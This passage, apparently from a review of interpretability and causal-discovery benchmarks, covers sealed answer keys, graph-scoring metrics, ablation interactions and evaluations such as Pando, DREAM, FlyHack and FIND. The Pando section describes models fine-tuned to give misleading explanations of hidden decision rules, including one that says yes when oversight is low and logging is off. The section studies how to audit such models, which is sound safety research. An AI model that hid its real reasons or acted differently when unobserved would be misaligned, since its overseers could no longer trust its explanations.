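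6. **Unseal the key and publish every result.** Anyone can now check the key against its hash. The failures matter because a lucky guess looks like a success when it is the only result published. If a guess has a 5% chance of passing and 20 teams guess, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The system is then public, and the next test needs a new one.

Even if these steps keep each system secret, contestants may still learn from practice examples what the generator's systems tend to look like. Reserving systems for scoring can help to some extent. CausalArena has 1,200 systems, of which 1,000 are synthetic, 100 describe operational processes such as healthcare delivery, and 100 follow scientific equations. Li and colleagues released half of each group and kept the other half for scoring, to be released in stages. Leaderboard entrants are also asked to disclose possible overlap between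 the benchmark and their method's training data.

The reserved half prevents a method from memorising the test systems. It protects less well against a method that has learned the generator, because both halves come from the same three groups. Li and colleagues found that rankings changed substantially between groups and that no method led in all of them. This could happen if methods were partly fitted to particular kinds of system, but the groups also differ in difficulty and in which assumptions hold, which could change the rankings too.

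### When the model can explain itself

A query budget doesn't stop a contestant from using its queries to ask the model for the rule. If the model answers truthfully, a tool that examines its internal values may get credit for information the contestant could have obtained by asking. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to measure this. Its motivation is auditing, which involves determining whether a seemingly helpful model is pursuing a hidden objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem.

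Pando contains 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each copy gives a yes-or-no answer about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy. The input has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. The hidden rule that determines the answer is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. In one example, the model answers yes because oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

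Zhong and colleagues trained the models in three ways. Some learned to give a faithful explanation after the decision, some learned to give only the decision, and the rest learned to give a confident explanation based on a different tree that shares no fields with the true one. With 20 models for each combination of training type, scenario (three) and tree depth (four), there were 720 models. They kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation inputs.

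The contestant in each test was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 received ten randomly chosen inputs with the studied model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those same inputs, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The contestant could not choose inputs or run anything else on the studied model. The baseline received the ten inputs and decisions without any tool output.

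One alternative was to ask the model, by starting its reply with its decision and "because" and letting it continue. The other tools looked inside:

- Gradients estimate how sensitive the decision is to each field.
- RelP, or relevance patching, is a modified version of the gradient method.
- The logit lens translates intermediate values into words.
- Token similarity compares intermediate values with the words of the input.
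- Sparse autoencoders break internal values into features that people can label.
- Circuit tracing follows the influence of such features through the network.

The table gives the percentage of held-out decisions predicted correctly.

| Added to the ten examples | Faithful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
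| RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Token similarity | 73.5 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself was the best method when its explanations were faithful, but slightly worse than using the examples alone when they were misleading. RelP and gradients were the only internal tools that reliably beat the baseline in all three conditions. Zhong and colleagues found that the other internal tools scored within about one percentage point of the baseline, except for circuit tracing, which scored 2.3 points below it in the faithful condition.

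Each figure is uncertain by about two points either way at 90% confidence, so the lead for plain gradients is small, but it is more convincing because it recurs. Among the models without explanation training, Zhong and colleagues found both gradient methods ahead of the baseline in all three scenarios.

The tools helped more with identifying which fields the rule used. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that were correct with the share of the rule's fields that were named. Without explanations, RelP scored 78.4% and the baseline 61.6%. For trees that used four fields, RelP led by 22.7 points on the fields but only 3.6 on the decisions. Such a tree has 16 endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them, so a contestant may identify the right fields without knowing how the model uses them.

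To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues extracted importance scores for each field from several of them. They measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on whether the field was in the rule, after accounting for which field it was and what value it had. This share was about 56% for RelP, 19% for gradients and at most 2.3% for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder methods. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which field was being scored, so they reflected the input more than the decision.

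Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can add. Let D be the examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) ),

where I measures how much W reveals about Y once everything else is known. If W reveals nothing new, the best possible predictor gains nothing from it.

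GPT-5.1 is not the best possible predictor. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. Without using the model's internals, it scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones, almost level with RelP's 78.7%. Some of RelP's advantage over the baseline may therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 make better use of the examples. The program also shows how much a contestant can gain from knowing the generator, since it was given the fact that the rule was a tree. RelP was still better at finding the fields, with an F1 of 75.6% against 70.7% when explanations were misleading.

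Zhong and colleagues then let Claude Code, an AI coding agent, try to improve the method being tested for about 25 hours. It tested 78 variants. The gains over RelP were one or two points of accuracy, mostly within the margin of error.

They argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder audits. That is reasonable for the tools as tested, but they used existing sparse autoencoders without retraining them on the fine-tuned models, and retraining might improve the results. The positive results also need careful interpretation, because each field is a labelled piece of text, so gradients are easy to add up by field.

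Pando measures whether a contestant can predict decisions on new inputs. Contestants don't have to produce a graph of the network's components or predict its outputs after an intervention. The planted tree specifies which inputs should matter, but Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the network computes its decision as a tree. They also released each model along with its planted rule, which is the answer key, so a future blind test would need new models.

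### Predicting experiments with unknown outcomes

The DREAM organisers had to decide years earlier what contestants should predict. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, which reports on DREAM3, describes an objection to asking for networks, which was that nobody knows the true network in a living cell. Critics wanted contestants to predict only what someone could measure. The organisers partly agreed and added such challenges, but they also kept network reconstruction and sometimes used simulated cells, which are less realistic but have a known network.

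DREAM4 did both with the same simulated networks. Its larger version had five networks of 100 genes each. Contestants received every gene's activity under normal conditions, over time after a disturbance, and after the organisers set each gene's transcription rate in turn to zero (a knockout) or to half its normal value. The organisers hid the graph and the numerical parameters, and asked contestants to rank the possible arrows by confidence.

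In a bonus round, contestants had to predict the activity of the remaining genes after 20 double knockouts in each network. They knew which two genes the organisers had knocked out each time, but had seen results only from single knockouts. A network of 100 genes has 4,950 possible pairs, so the round tested about 0.4% of them.

Greenfield and colleagues tied for first among 19 teams at ranking the arrows. Their method compared how far each gene's level moved from normal when another gene was knocked out with how much that level usually varied. It produced a ranking but no functions, so it could not predict any double knockout. An evaluator who scored only the graph would have missed this limitation.

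For the bonus round, Greenfield and colleagues used a different method, which fitted equations for how the genes affect one another and started its calculation from the genes' normal levels. After seeing the results, they started it instead from a weighted average of the gene levels in the two single knockouts, and the predictions became about ten times as accurate. The improvement is plausible because the data it needed had been available from the beginning, but the new result is not blind.

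A high score on joint interventions may require little knowledge of how components interact. In the two-copy system, ablating B alone or C alone leaves Y at 1 on the input (1,1). Averaging the two results predicts 1 for the double ablation, but the true answer is 0. If most pairs in a test do not interact this way, averaging could score well and still miss every redundant pair.

Researchers continued to use the double knockouts after the challenge ended. *dynGENIE3* reports that, in every network, its predictions correlated better with the true values than those of a baseline that left the remaining genes at their normal levels. Many individual predictions were still far from correct. Because the challenge was over, this was a test on held-out outcomes but not a sealed competition.

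A later DREAM challenge used real breast cancer cells. The organisers withheld the data for one inhibitor, a drug that blocks particular proteins, and evaluated 73 methods, according to *Prophetic Granger Causality to infer gene regulatory networks*. *Data-driven reverse engineering of signaling pathways using ensembles of dynamic models* explains that contestants in this part of the challenge knew the proteins' real names and that the organisers encouraged them to use existing knowledge. Using that knowledge is sensible if the aim is to understand cancer, but when the aim is to test a method, it mixes what the method learned from the data with what biologists already knew.

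Another challenge, in DREAM3, gave contestants measurements of four proteins, hid their names, and asked for each one's type, such as kinase or phosphatase. A DREAM5 challenge hid decoy genes among the real ones. The decoys made up about 5% of the total, and their values were drawn at random from the rest of the data. An evaluator could also add decoy components to a neural network that vary with the input but never affect the output, to catch methods that mistake activity for influence.

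### Hiding the right thing

For his challenge, Casper trained an image classifier and a small transformer on labels he had generated with two secret functions, then asked researchers to recover the functions and explain how the networks worked. He wanted to give them a problem they had not picked for being easy to interpret.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn report solving the first part in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The secret function compared each image of a handwritten digit with one particular image. It labeled the digit 1 if the two images were very similar or very different, and 0 otherwise. The network had developed detectors for both extremes. Heimersheim supported the explanation with interventions on the network.

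The second function combined several inequalities on a pair of numbers, and nobody recovered it. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explain how the transformer assigned its labels but argue that it had never learned the original function. According to Casper, the transformer seemed to label each point by interpolating from nearby ones. He had asked for the function, but he accepted their answer "with an asterisk".

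His decision was probably right. The answer key described the program that made the training data, but the network had learned another way to produce similar labels. If a computer had marked the answers against that key, it would have rejected a good explanation of the network. Sealing a key doesn't correct errors in it, so the evaluator must make the checks described in the previous section before sealing it.

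But Casper could also decide what counted as a solution after reading a submission. A blind test should set the criteria beforehand, for instance by scoring predictions about interventions on the network itself. It should also record how many people tried. Casper mentions that several others got stuck on one or both challenges, but without a full count, the methods' success rate is unknown.

There seems to be no published benchmark that hides a neural network's graph, its components' roles and its outputs under held-out interventions, and requires contestants to supply all three. ReplaySCM comes closest. It scores submitted formulas on held-out interventions, but it has no neural network to interpret.

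DREAM4 hid the graph and the double-knockout results but did not require participants to identify roles. The DREAM3 protein challenge required only roles, CausalArena requires only a graph, and Pando requires only decisions on ordinary inputs. A combined test could use a network trained with InterpBench's strict method, because the program planted in the network specifies both the graph and the roles. The evaluator could then shuffle the attention heads, run a set of joint ablations in advance, and hide the outcomes with the rest of the answer key.

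## How is a recovered graph compared with the true one?

Once the true graph is revealed, the evaluator can count the arrows on which it and a submitted graph agree. In the rival account of the two-copy system, Y copies A directly, while B and C also copy A but affect nothing. This graph has five arrows: x1 → A, x2 → A, A → B, A → C and A → Y. The first four are correct and A → Y is false. The graph also lacks two of the six true arrows, B → Y and C → Y.

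### Counting arrows

Precision is the share of the reported arrows that are true, here 4/5. Recall is the share of the true arrows that the method reported, here 4/6. Precision rewards caution, because a method that reports only one arrow, and gets it right, scores 1. Recall rewards generosity, because a method that reports every possible arrow also scores 1. F1 combines the two so that neither strategy pays. If TP is the number of true arrows reported, FP the number of false arrows reported and FN the number of true arrows missed, then

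F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN) = 8 / (8 + 1 + 2) = 8/11, or about 0.73.

Structural Hamming distance is the number of changes needed to turn the reported graph into the true one. The rival's distance is 3, one each for removing A → Y, adding B → Y and adding C → Y. This measure gives no credit for the arrows a method finds, so it can favour a method that reports nothing. An empty graph is at distance 6 from the two-copy system, and a graph with all six true arrows and seven false ones is at distance 7. F1 ranks them in the opposite order, with 0 for the empty graph and 0.63 for the other. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) gives the same warning about sparse graphs, which have few of the possible arrows.

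Definitions of the distance also differ. If a method reports B → A when the true edge is A → B, *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) counts one reversal, but *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) counts a removal and an addition. A benchmark therefore has to specify how it counts reversed edges.

Two graphs at the same Hamming distance from the true graph can lead to very different numbers of errors in estimated intervention effects. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, compare two wrong graphs of a five-variable system, one with an extra arrow and one with a reversed arrow, both at Hamming distance 1. Suppose an analyst uses each graph to choose which variables to control for when estimating, from observational data, how an intervention on one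 variable would affect another. The extra arrow causes no errors, while the reversed one can cause errors for 8 of the 20 ordered pairs of variables.

Peters and Bühlmann propose counting such pairs instead, but their measure gives a perfect score to any graph that contains all the true arrows, however many false ones it adds. The rival account gets 2 errors out of a possible 30, both for interventions on Y. The measure doesn't penalize it for leaving out B's effect on Y, because it gives B the right parent and so identifies the right variable to control for. This scoring makes sense for estimating effects from a table of data, but it is poorly suited to a benchmark that tests whether the graph itself is correct.

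These measures do not assess the functions, so an answer can have a perfect graph and still predict the effects of ablations incorrectly. Some answers in ReplaySCM likewise score well on arrows but make wrong predictions.

### Direct and indirect causes

The rival's false arrow from A to Y is an easy mistake to make. Forcing A to 0 can switch Y off, but A affects Y only indirectly, through B and C, so the true graph has no arrow from A to Y. A method that ablates one component at a time and draws an arrow from it to everything that changes will produce many false arrows of this kind.

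An evaluator could instead score whether one variable influences another by any route, direct or indirect. The true system has 13 pairs in which one variable is upstream of another. The rival graph implies 11 of these pairs and no others, so its F1 rises to 0.92.

Whether a cause is direct also depends on which components the graph includes. If the graph leaves out B and C, A → Y is a correct arrow because no included component lies between A and Y. The table shows the same rival account's scores under five rules.

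| What the evaluator compares | Reported items that are true | True items reported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrows | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 | 0.73 |
| Arrows on a path to the output | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 0.44 |
| Components on a path to the output | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0.80 |
| Influence by any route | 11 of 11 | 11 of 13 | 0.92 |
| Arrows, with B and C left out | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

The low score in the second row matters for circuit discovery because a circuit normally contains only parts that contribute to the output. The rival's arrows into B and C don't lead to the output, so a method that trims dead ends would remove them and lose credit for two arrows that are in the true graph.

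### Rankings and cutoffs

Many discovery methods rank connections by estimated importance, and someone has to choose how many to keep. That choice changes the F1 score even though the ranking stays the same. Suppose a method ranks the arrows of the two-copy system as x1 → A, x2 → A, A → Y, A → B, A → C, B → Y, C → Y, followed by all the others. Keeping the first two arrows gives an F1 of 0.50, keeping five gives the rival account with an F1 of 0.73, and keeping seven gives 0.92.

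AUROC, which Gupta and colleagues used on InterpBench, doesn't need a cutoff. It measures how often a true arrow ranks above a false one. The score depends on which false arrows the evaluator counts, and including impossible ones, such as arrows that run backwards in the order of computation, raises it for any sensible method. If the evaluator counts only forward arrows, there are 9 false ones and 6 × 9 = 54 pairs of a true and a false arrow. The method ranks the false arrow A → Y above four true ones, so it gets 4 pairs wrong and its AUROC is 0.93. If the evaluator also counts backward arrows, there are 24 false ones and 144 pairs, and the same ranking scores 0.97.

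Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how much such choices matter in trained networks. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They then compared the circuits of an ordinary network with those of a version in which training had held 75% of the weights at zero. Their measure was the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number that appear in either set. (For the arrows of the rival account and the true graph, it is 4/7.)

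In Sheng and Fu's comparison of two networks, the tie-breaking rule made the circuits look more similar than the scores justified. Each attention head's score was the number of selected connections that ran through it, and many heads tied. The program broke ties by the heads' position in a list, which favoured the same positions in both networks. On proofs that both networks got right, the ten top-scoring heads had an average overlap of 0.666. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed. Shuffling each network's heads separately, as in a blinded test, would also have removed this false agreement.

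In one comparison, the two networks' groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, only slightly more than the 0.155 for random choices weighted by score. A high overlap can also be close to chance. Two extractions from the same sparse network overlapped by nearly 0.8, but random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, because there were few groups to choose from. A benchmark should therefore report what a random answer would score.

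Sheng and Fu had no known true graph to compare against, so the low overlap between the networks could be a real difference. This uncertainty doesn't affect the result about ties, since only the tie-breaking rule changed.

They also tested the level of detail. An attention head's "queries" and "keys" determine where it reads, and a graph can represent them as one node or two. At their main setting, this choice changed the average share of components in the circuit by at most 2.4 percentage points. The cutoff, a fixed budget for the model's loss (its prediction error), mattered more. Each circuit was supposed to be the smallest one tested that stayed within this budget. Raising the budget from 0.04 to 0.20 shrank the average circuit from about 62,000 components to about 41,000.

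The choice of budget also changed a conclusion about training. At the strictest budget, the largest circuits came from networks trained on single-rule proofs and then multi-rule ones before reinforcement learning. At every looser budget tested, they came from networks trained only on single-rule proofs beforehand. A paper that reported only one budget would have presented one of these results as a general effect of training.

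### Measuring every connection in a model of fly vision

An evaluator can also work without a planted circuit by measuring what happens when each connection is removed. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) does this for flyvis, a neural network whose wiring follows the anatomical map of the fruit fly's visual system. The network has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, and other researchers had trained it to estimate motion in films. All the connections from one cell type to another share a trained strength, so there are 604 connection classes to test.

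Dhawan intervened on every class in ten trained versions of the network and for two behaviours. One was the motion the network reports for a moving grating, and the other was the reversed motion it reports when the grating's light and dark stripes swap at each step. If M is the size of the behaviour in the intact network and M₋ⱼ its size after an intervention on class j, the effect is

eⱼ = (M − M₋ⱼ) / M.

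These measurements are the ground truth for attribution methods, which estimate all 604 effects at once from gradients. Each estimate depends on what the method assumes will replace the connection's signal. One version of Dhawan's scores estimates the effect of setting a connection to zero, but Dhawan's main intervention replaced the connection's signal with its average over other films, in which the pattern moved in other directions. If a connection carries a large but steady signal, zeroing it could change a great deal, while replacing the signal with its average changes almost nothing.

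Dhawan therefore built a second version of each score for the replacement actually made. For edge attribution patching, the second version subtracts the estimated effect of putting the average signal back in. The table compares both versions with the measured effects of average replacement. It also includes integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path between two states of the network.

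| Method | Score built for | AUROC | Share of true top 20 in its own top 20 | Rank correlation, ordinary motion | Rank correlation, reversed motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Edge attribution patching | Average | 0.970 | 0.655 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | 0.918 | 0.440 | 0.122 | 0.007 |
| Integrated gradients | Average | 0.947 | 0.505 | 0.565 | 0.385 |

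Rank correlation compares two complete rankings. It is 1 when their orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over both behaviours, edge attribution patching has a rank correlation of 0.872 when it matches the intervention and 0.126 when it does not. AUROC falls only from 0.970 to 0.933, so an evaluator using AUROC alone would hardly notice the mismatch.

The collapse doesn't show up in AUROC, which depends only on whether the 20 connections with the largest effects rank above the other 584, not on the order within each group. A method that ranked the top 20 correctly and the other 584 in reverse order would have an AUROC of 1 and a rank correlation of −0.81.

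The mismatched score was wrong about the sizes of the effects that matter. When Dhawan compared only connections from the measured top 100, its correlation was 0.132, against 0.783 for the matched score. This is stronger evidence than the low correlation over all 604 connections, which might not matter much because the order of connections that do almost nothing is mostly noise.

Even with an AUROC of 0.970, a method can rank many of the true top-20 connections outside its first 20 places. That score means that, on average, about 17 of the 584 lesser connections (3%) rank above a top-20 connection. The matched method put only about 13 of the true top 20 in its first 20 places.

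### Circuits with no route from input to output

Dhawan next used eight film clips to test whether a small set of connections could reproduce the behaviour alone. A set passed a clip if, with every other connection ablated, the network output a direction and speed similar to the full network's, without runaway activity. The search added connections one at a time and succeeded if the set passed at least six clips.

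When the ablation replaced the other connections with zeros, no search succeeded within 60 connections. When it replaced each of them with its average over the same clip, 16 of 20 searches succeeded, typically with four or five connections. Although that would be a very compact circuit, 13 of those 16 sets contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the part of the network that outputs the motion signal.

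A connection's average over a clip of rightward motion differs from its average over a clip of leftward motion, so the supposedly ablated connections still carried information about the direction. The two-copy system is the extreme case, because a component has only one value on each input and its "average over the same input" is that value. Replacing everything with such averages changes nothing, so even the empty circuit would be perfectly faithful. An evaluator can catch some of these failures by checking that a submitted circuit has a route from input to output.

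Leakage doesn't explain why the zero-ablation searches failed. Individual effects are also a poor guide to a mechanism, even when all of them have been measured. Dhawan ranked the connections by their true individual effects under zero ablation, and the networks typically needed the top 320 of the 604 connections to pass six clips. With the ranking from edge attribution patching, they typically needed all 604. Zeroing hundreds of connections at once can put a network in an abnormal state, so these numbers may exaggerate how much of the network the behaviour uses.

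The two-copy system has the same problem without any abnormal states. If an experimenter cuts one arrow at a time by sending a 0 along it, only cutting x1 → A or x2 → A affects the output. Cutting any of the other four has no effect, because one copy still works. An answer key made from these measurements would contain only two of the six arrows, so a method that found all six would be marked wrong on four. FlyHack's measurements are an excellent key for methods meant to predict the effects of single interventions, but they are not enough to check a complete graph.

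Dhawan's networks also show how the unit of description affects a circuit's apparent size. In another experiment, Dhawan tried to preserve the direction preferences of the cells that detect motion. In one network, it was enough to add four cell types to a fixed core. These brought in 101 connection classes, and the network still passed the same test after Dhawan removed all but 13 of them. However, the test did not limit how strongly the cells responded. When Dhawan added such a limit, only two of the six successful sets of cell types still passed.

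### Is a composed task's graph the union of its parts' graphs?

A network that can do two tasks may do their combination by running one circuit and then the other. Even in this simple case, merging the reference graphs for the two tasks would not give a complete reference graph for the combination. The merged graph could contain every component, but it would lack the edges that carry the first circuit's output to the second, because neither task needs them on its own.

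In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained one transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or writing it twice. They looked for each operation's circuit by learning which individual neuron outputs they could replace with averages. On four operations compiled with Tracr, the method recovered every neuron in the known circuits. The trained network had no known circuits for comparison. Most pairs of circuits found in it had a Jaccard overlap of 0.20 to 0.30, and the smallest circuit, for copying a string, lay largely inside the others.

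Merging circuits produced some new abilities. The circuits for "repeat" (write the string twice) and "reverse" both failed at "echo" (write the string, then its last symbol again), but their union got 78% of echo problems right. Merging could also destroy an ability. The repeat circuit solved 86% of repeat problems, but its union with the swap circuit solved none.

Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the added components shift the network's internal values towards those of another task. The averages may also be responsible, because everything outside the swap–repeat union was set to its average over swap problems. These problems all contain the instruction to swap, so the averages could have carried that instruction, much as the averages in the fly model carried the direction of motion.

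These experiments tested unions of circuits on other single operations. They did not compare the circuit for a composed operation, such as "reverse, then swap", with the circuits for reversing and swapping. They therefore show that circuits share parts, but not whether the graph for a composed operation is the union of the graphs for its component operations.

Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit for a composed proof and one for each rule it uses, then counted the components that appeared only in the composed circuit. One of their composed proofs derives "(p and q) or r" from p and q, using a rule for "and" and a rule for "or". In the networks that gained most on composed proofs, these extra components made up 34% of the composed circuit under one range of training formats and 16% under a wider range. In the other networks, they made up at most about 5%.

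An extra component may be an alternative route rather than a new part of the mechanism. If the two-copy system were part of a larger task, a search might pick the route through B for the small task and the route through C for the large one. C would then look like an addition, although the small task could have used it too. Ablation can help to tell these cases apart. Sheng and Fu ablated all the extra components at once in the sparse network after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the five composed tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or above. Some of the extra components therefore contributed to the composed tasks but were not needed for the single rules.

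The ordinary network gave a different result for the "(p and q) or r" proofs. Its composed circuit had 53,950 extra components, and ablating all of them left accuracy unchanged at 53.5%. A graph comparison would count every one as a difference between the composed task and its parts. An evaluator who wants a key for a composed task should plant and check the whole composed circuit, because merging the parts' keys can miss components that matter, and extracting a new circuit can add thousands of irrelevant ones.

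## How can a benchmark check what each component is said to do?

A method can recover every arrow of the two-copy system and still infer that Y is B AND C when it is B OR C. It is then wrong about what B and C do, because it treats both as necessary for Y when each is a backup for the other.

An evaluator can check the claim "B copies A", which describes the function B computes, by setting A and reading B. Watching B's input and output cannot confirm the claim "B is a spare for C", which describes a relation between components, because B copies A whether or not it is a spare. To check that claim, the evaluator has to ablate B and C separately and then together.

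### Single and joint ablations

Let D be the damage from an ablation, measured here as the share of the four inputs on which Y changes. The interaction between B and C is the damage from ablating both, minus the damage from ablating each alone:

J(B, C) = D(B and C) − D(B) − D(C).

| Rule for Y | D(B) | D(C) | D(B and C) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B OR C | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| B AND C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

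A positive J indicates redundancy, since the damage appears only when both components are gone. A negative J indicates complementary components, which work only as a pair, so once one is gone, removing the other does no further harm. If J is zero, the two effects add up.

If A feeds B and only B feeds the output, ablating either one stops the signal, and ablating both has no further effect. J is then negative, even though A and B are successive steps in a chain. An evaluator needs the graph to distinguish this case from a complementary pair.

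J also depends on how the evaluator measures damage. Suppose two components each add 1 to a numerical output. Removing one changes the output by 1 and removing both changes it by 2, so J is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If the evaluator squares the changes, J is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and the components look redundant even though neither backs up the other.

### A system with planted relations

Michał Tomaszewski applies this formula in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, a single-author preprint that tests his own method on systems he built. The 24 components of each system have these planted roles:

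| Role | Number | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 components | Removing one does a lot of damage |
| Redundant | 3 pairs | Removing one does little, but removing both disables their module |
| Complementary | 3 pairs | Removing either one disables their module |
| Replaceable | 2 pairs | Removing the active member does damage, and putting its idle duplicate in its place repairs it |
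| Peripheral | 3 components | Removing one does little damage |
| Neutral | 2 components | Removing one does nothing |

The duplicate in a replaceable pair stays idle until the experimenter swaps it in, whereas the backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate automatically for the loss of the main heads.

The method ablates some single components and pairs of components, then trains a program to predict the damage from other ablations. Tomaszewski measures damage by the average squared change in the output, which could produce the false redundancy described above. But before each run, he checked that ablating the planted components caused the pattern of damage their roles require.

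The program had no access to the roles, and nobody ran the held-out ablations until its predictions were fixed. It started with some information about the structure, because its input included how similar the components were in their connections and activity.

In the first experiment, the program received all 24 single ablations, 56 of the 276 possible pairs and 8 substitutions for each of 20 systems. The table compares the program with a method that uses only the single ablations. The score for critical components is AUROC. The other scores are average precision, which is high when the true pairs come near the top of a ranking.

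| Role | Trained program | Single ablations only |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redundant | 0.541 | 0.011 |
| Replaceable | 0.746 | 0.064 |
| Complementary | 0.016 | 0.011 |

Ranking components by the size of their weights or by gradients also identified the critical ones perfectly, so a benchmark that tested only which components matter could not have told these methods apart.

The 0.011 in the right-hand column is the score expected by chance. Adding up single effects predicts no interaction for any pair, so all 276 pairs tie, and the score is just the share of true pairs, 3 out of 276. The program was therefore far better than chance at finding redundant pairs but barely better at finding complementary ones.

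Tomaszewski also reports that it predicted the correct sign of J for 58 of the 60 redundant pairs, but it got the sign right for only 18% of the complementary pairs. The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that called every interaction positive would get all the redundant pairs right and all the complementary pairs wrong. The average precision is better evidence, since it depends on picking out three pairs among hundreds.

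He leaves the cause of the failure open. The information was available in principle, because anyone who ran all 276 pair ablations could compute J for each pair by subtraction. The attempt to infer the rest from 56 of them failed. Running every pair is practical with 24 components, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs.

### Do known roles improve predictions?

A correct account of each component's role should help predict the results of ablations that nobody has run. The next table gives the average error on held-out pairs in the same experiment. The right-hand column covers only planted interacting pairs that Tomaszewski deliberately held out.

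| Prediction method | All held-out pairs | Planted interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two single effects | 0.0039 | 0.0538 |
| Program trained on single ablations | 0.0410 | 0.0208 |
| Program trained on single and pair ablations | 0.0268 | 0.0278 |

Simple addition performed best overall because most pairs hardly interact, but it performed worst on the pairs that do. The pair ablations reduced the program's overall error, but the program did slightly better on the interacting pairs without them.

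A second experiment, on 30 new systems, increased the number of pair ablations from 4 to 56. This reduced the held-out error from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and raised the rank correlation between predicted and true damage from 0.63 to 0.88. But the gain on the planted interacting pairs was not statistically reliable, so much of the improvement may have come from ordinary pairs. Choosing pairs by a rule that favoured similar-looking components worked no better than choosing them at random.

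In a third experiment, the program had to choose which of six pairs would do the least damage if switched off. Tomaszewski scored each choice from 0 for the best pair to 1 for the worst. When the choice depended on redundancy, the program averaged 0.01 and simple addition averaged 0.33. Addition did better on ordinary pairs, averaging 0.006 to the program's 0.21, and both did badly when complementary pairs were involved. Overall, the program averaged 0.26 and addition 0.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

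Tomaszewski fixed his main hypotheses in advance and reports the ones that failed, which makes the positive results more credible. But those results come from one kind of small artificial system, and he designed both the system and the method.

### Scoring a function described in words

If a method submits a component's function as code, the evaluator can run the code and compare its outputs with the component's. Most interpretability work describes functions in words, which are harder to score.

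*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark for both kinds of answer. It has over 2,000 functions with known descriptions. One reverses a word and then replaces a letter, and another returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. Language models could try any inputs before describing a function. The best model failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it found the general pattern but missed an exception. No function was part of a larger network, so the benchmark did not test relations between components.

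In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) applied the test to real language models. They collected six circuits whose components human researchers had already described. In the circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John", for example, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and other heads stop them from attending to the wrong name.

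The agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and 20 example prompts. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, ran an average of 14 experiments, including patching, and wrote a description. Claude then sorted the components into groups with similar roles.

A second model, GPT-5, marked the descriptions by matching each one to the closest published description for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues marked the groups using optimal matching, which avoids comparing names. Suppose the true groups are {1,2,3}, {4,5} and {6}, and the agent reports {1,2}, {3,4,5} and {6}. The table shows how many components each true group shares with each reported group.

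| | Reported {1,2} | Reported {3,4,5} | Reported {6} |
|---|---|---|---|
| True {1,2,3} | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| True {4,5} | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| True {6} | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The evaluator pairs each true group with a different reported group to make the total as large as possible. The best pairing, in bold, gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 of 6, with only component 3 in the wrong place.

This score also needs a baseline. Putting all six components in one group would score 3 of 6. One published circuit tracks which object is in which box, and 40 of its 64 listed heads belong to a single group, so putting every head in one group would score 62.5%. Another circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Its published groups are eight attention heads that find the starting year and four MLPs that favour larger numbers. Sorting the components by type would reproduce those groups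 exactly, without any experiment.

Haklay and colleagues found that the agent's answers were reasonably close to the published accounts but usually did not match them completely. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and wrote its answer in one pass, did about as well. The agent's ability to design its own experiments therefore did not noticeably raise its scores.

### When the published answer is doubtful or already known

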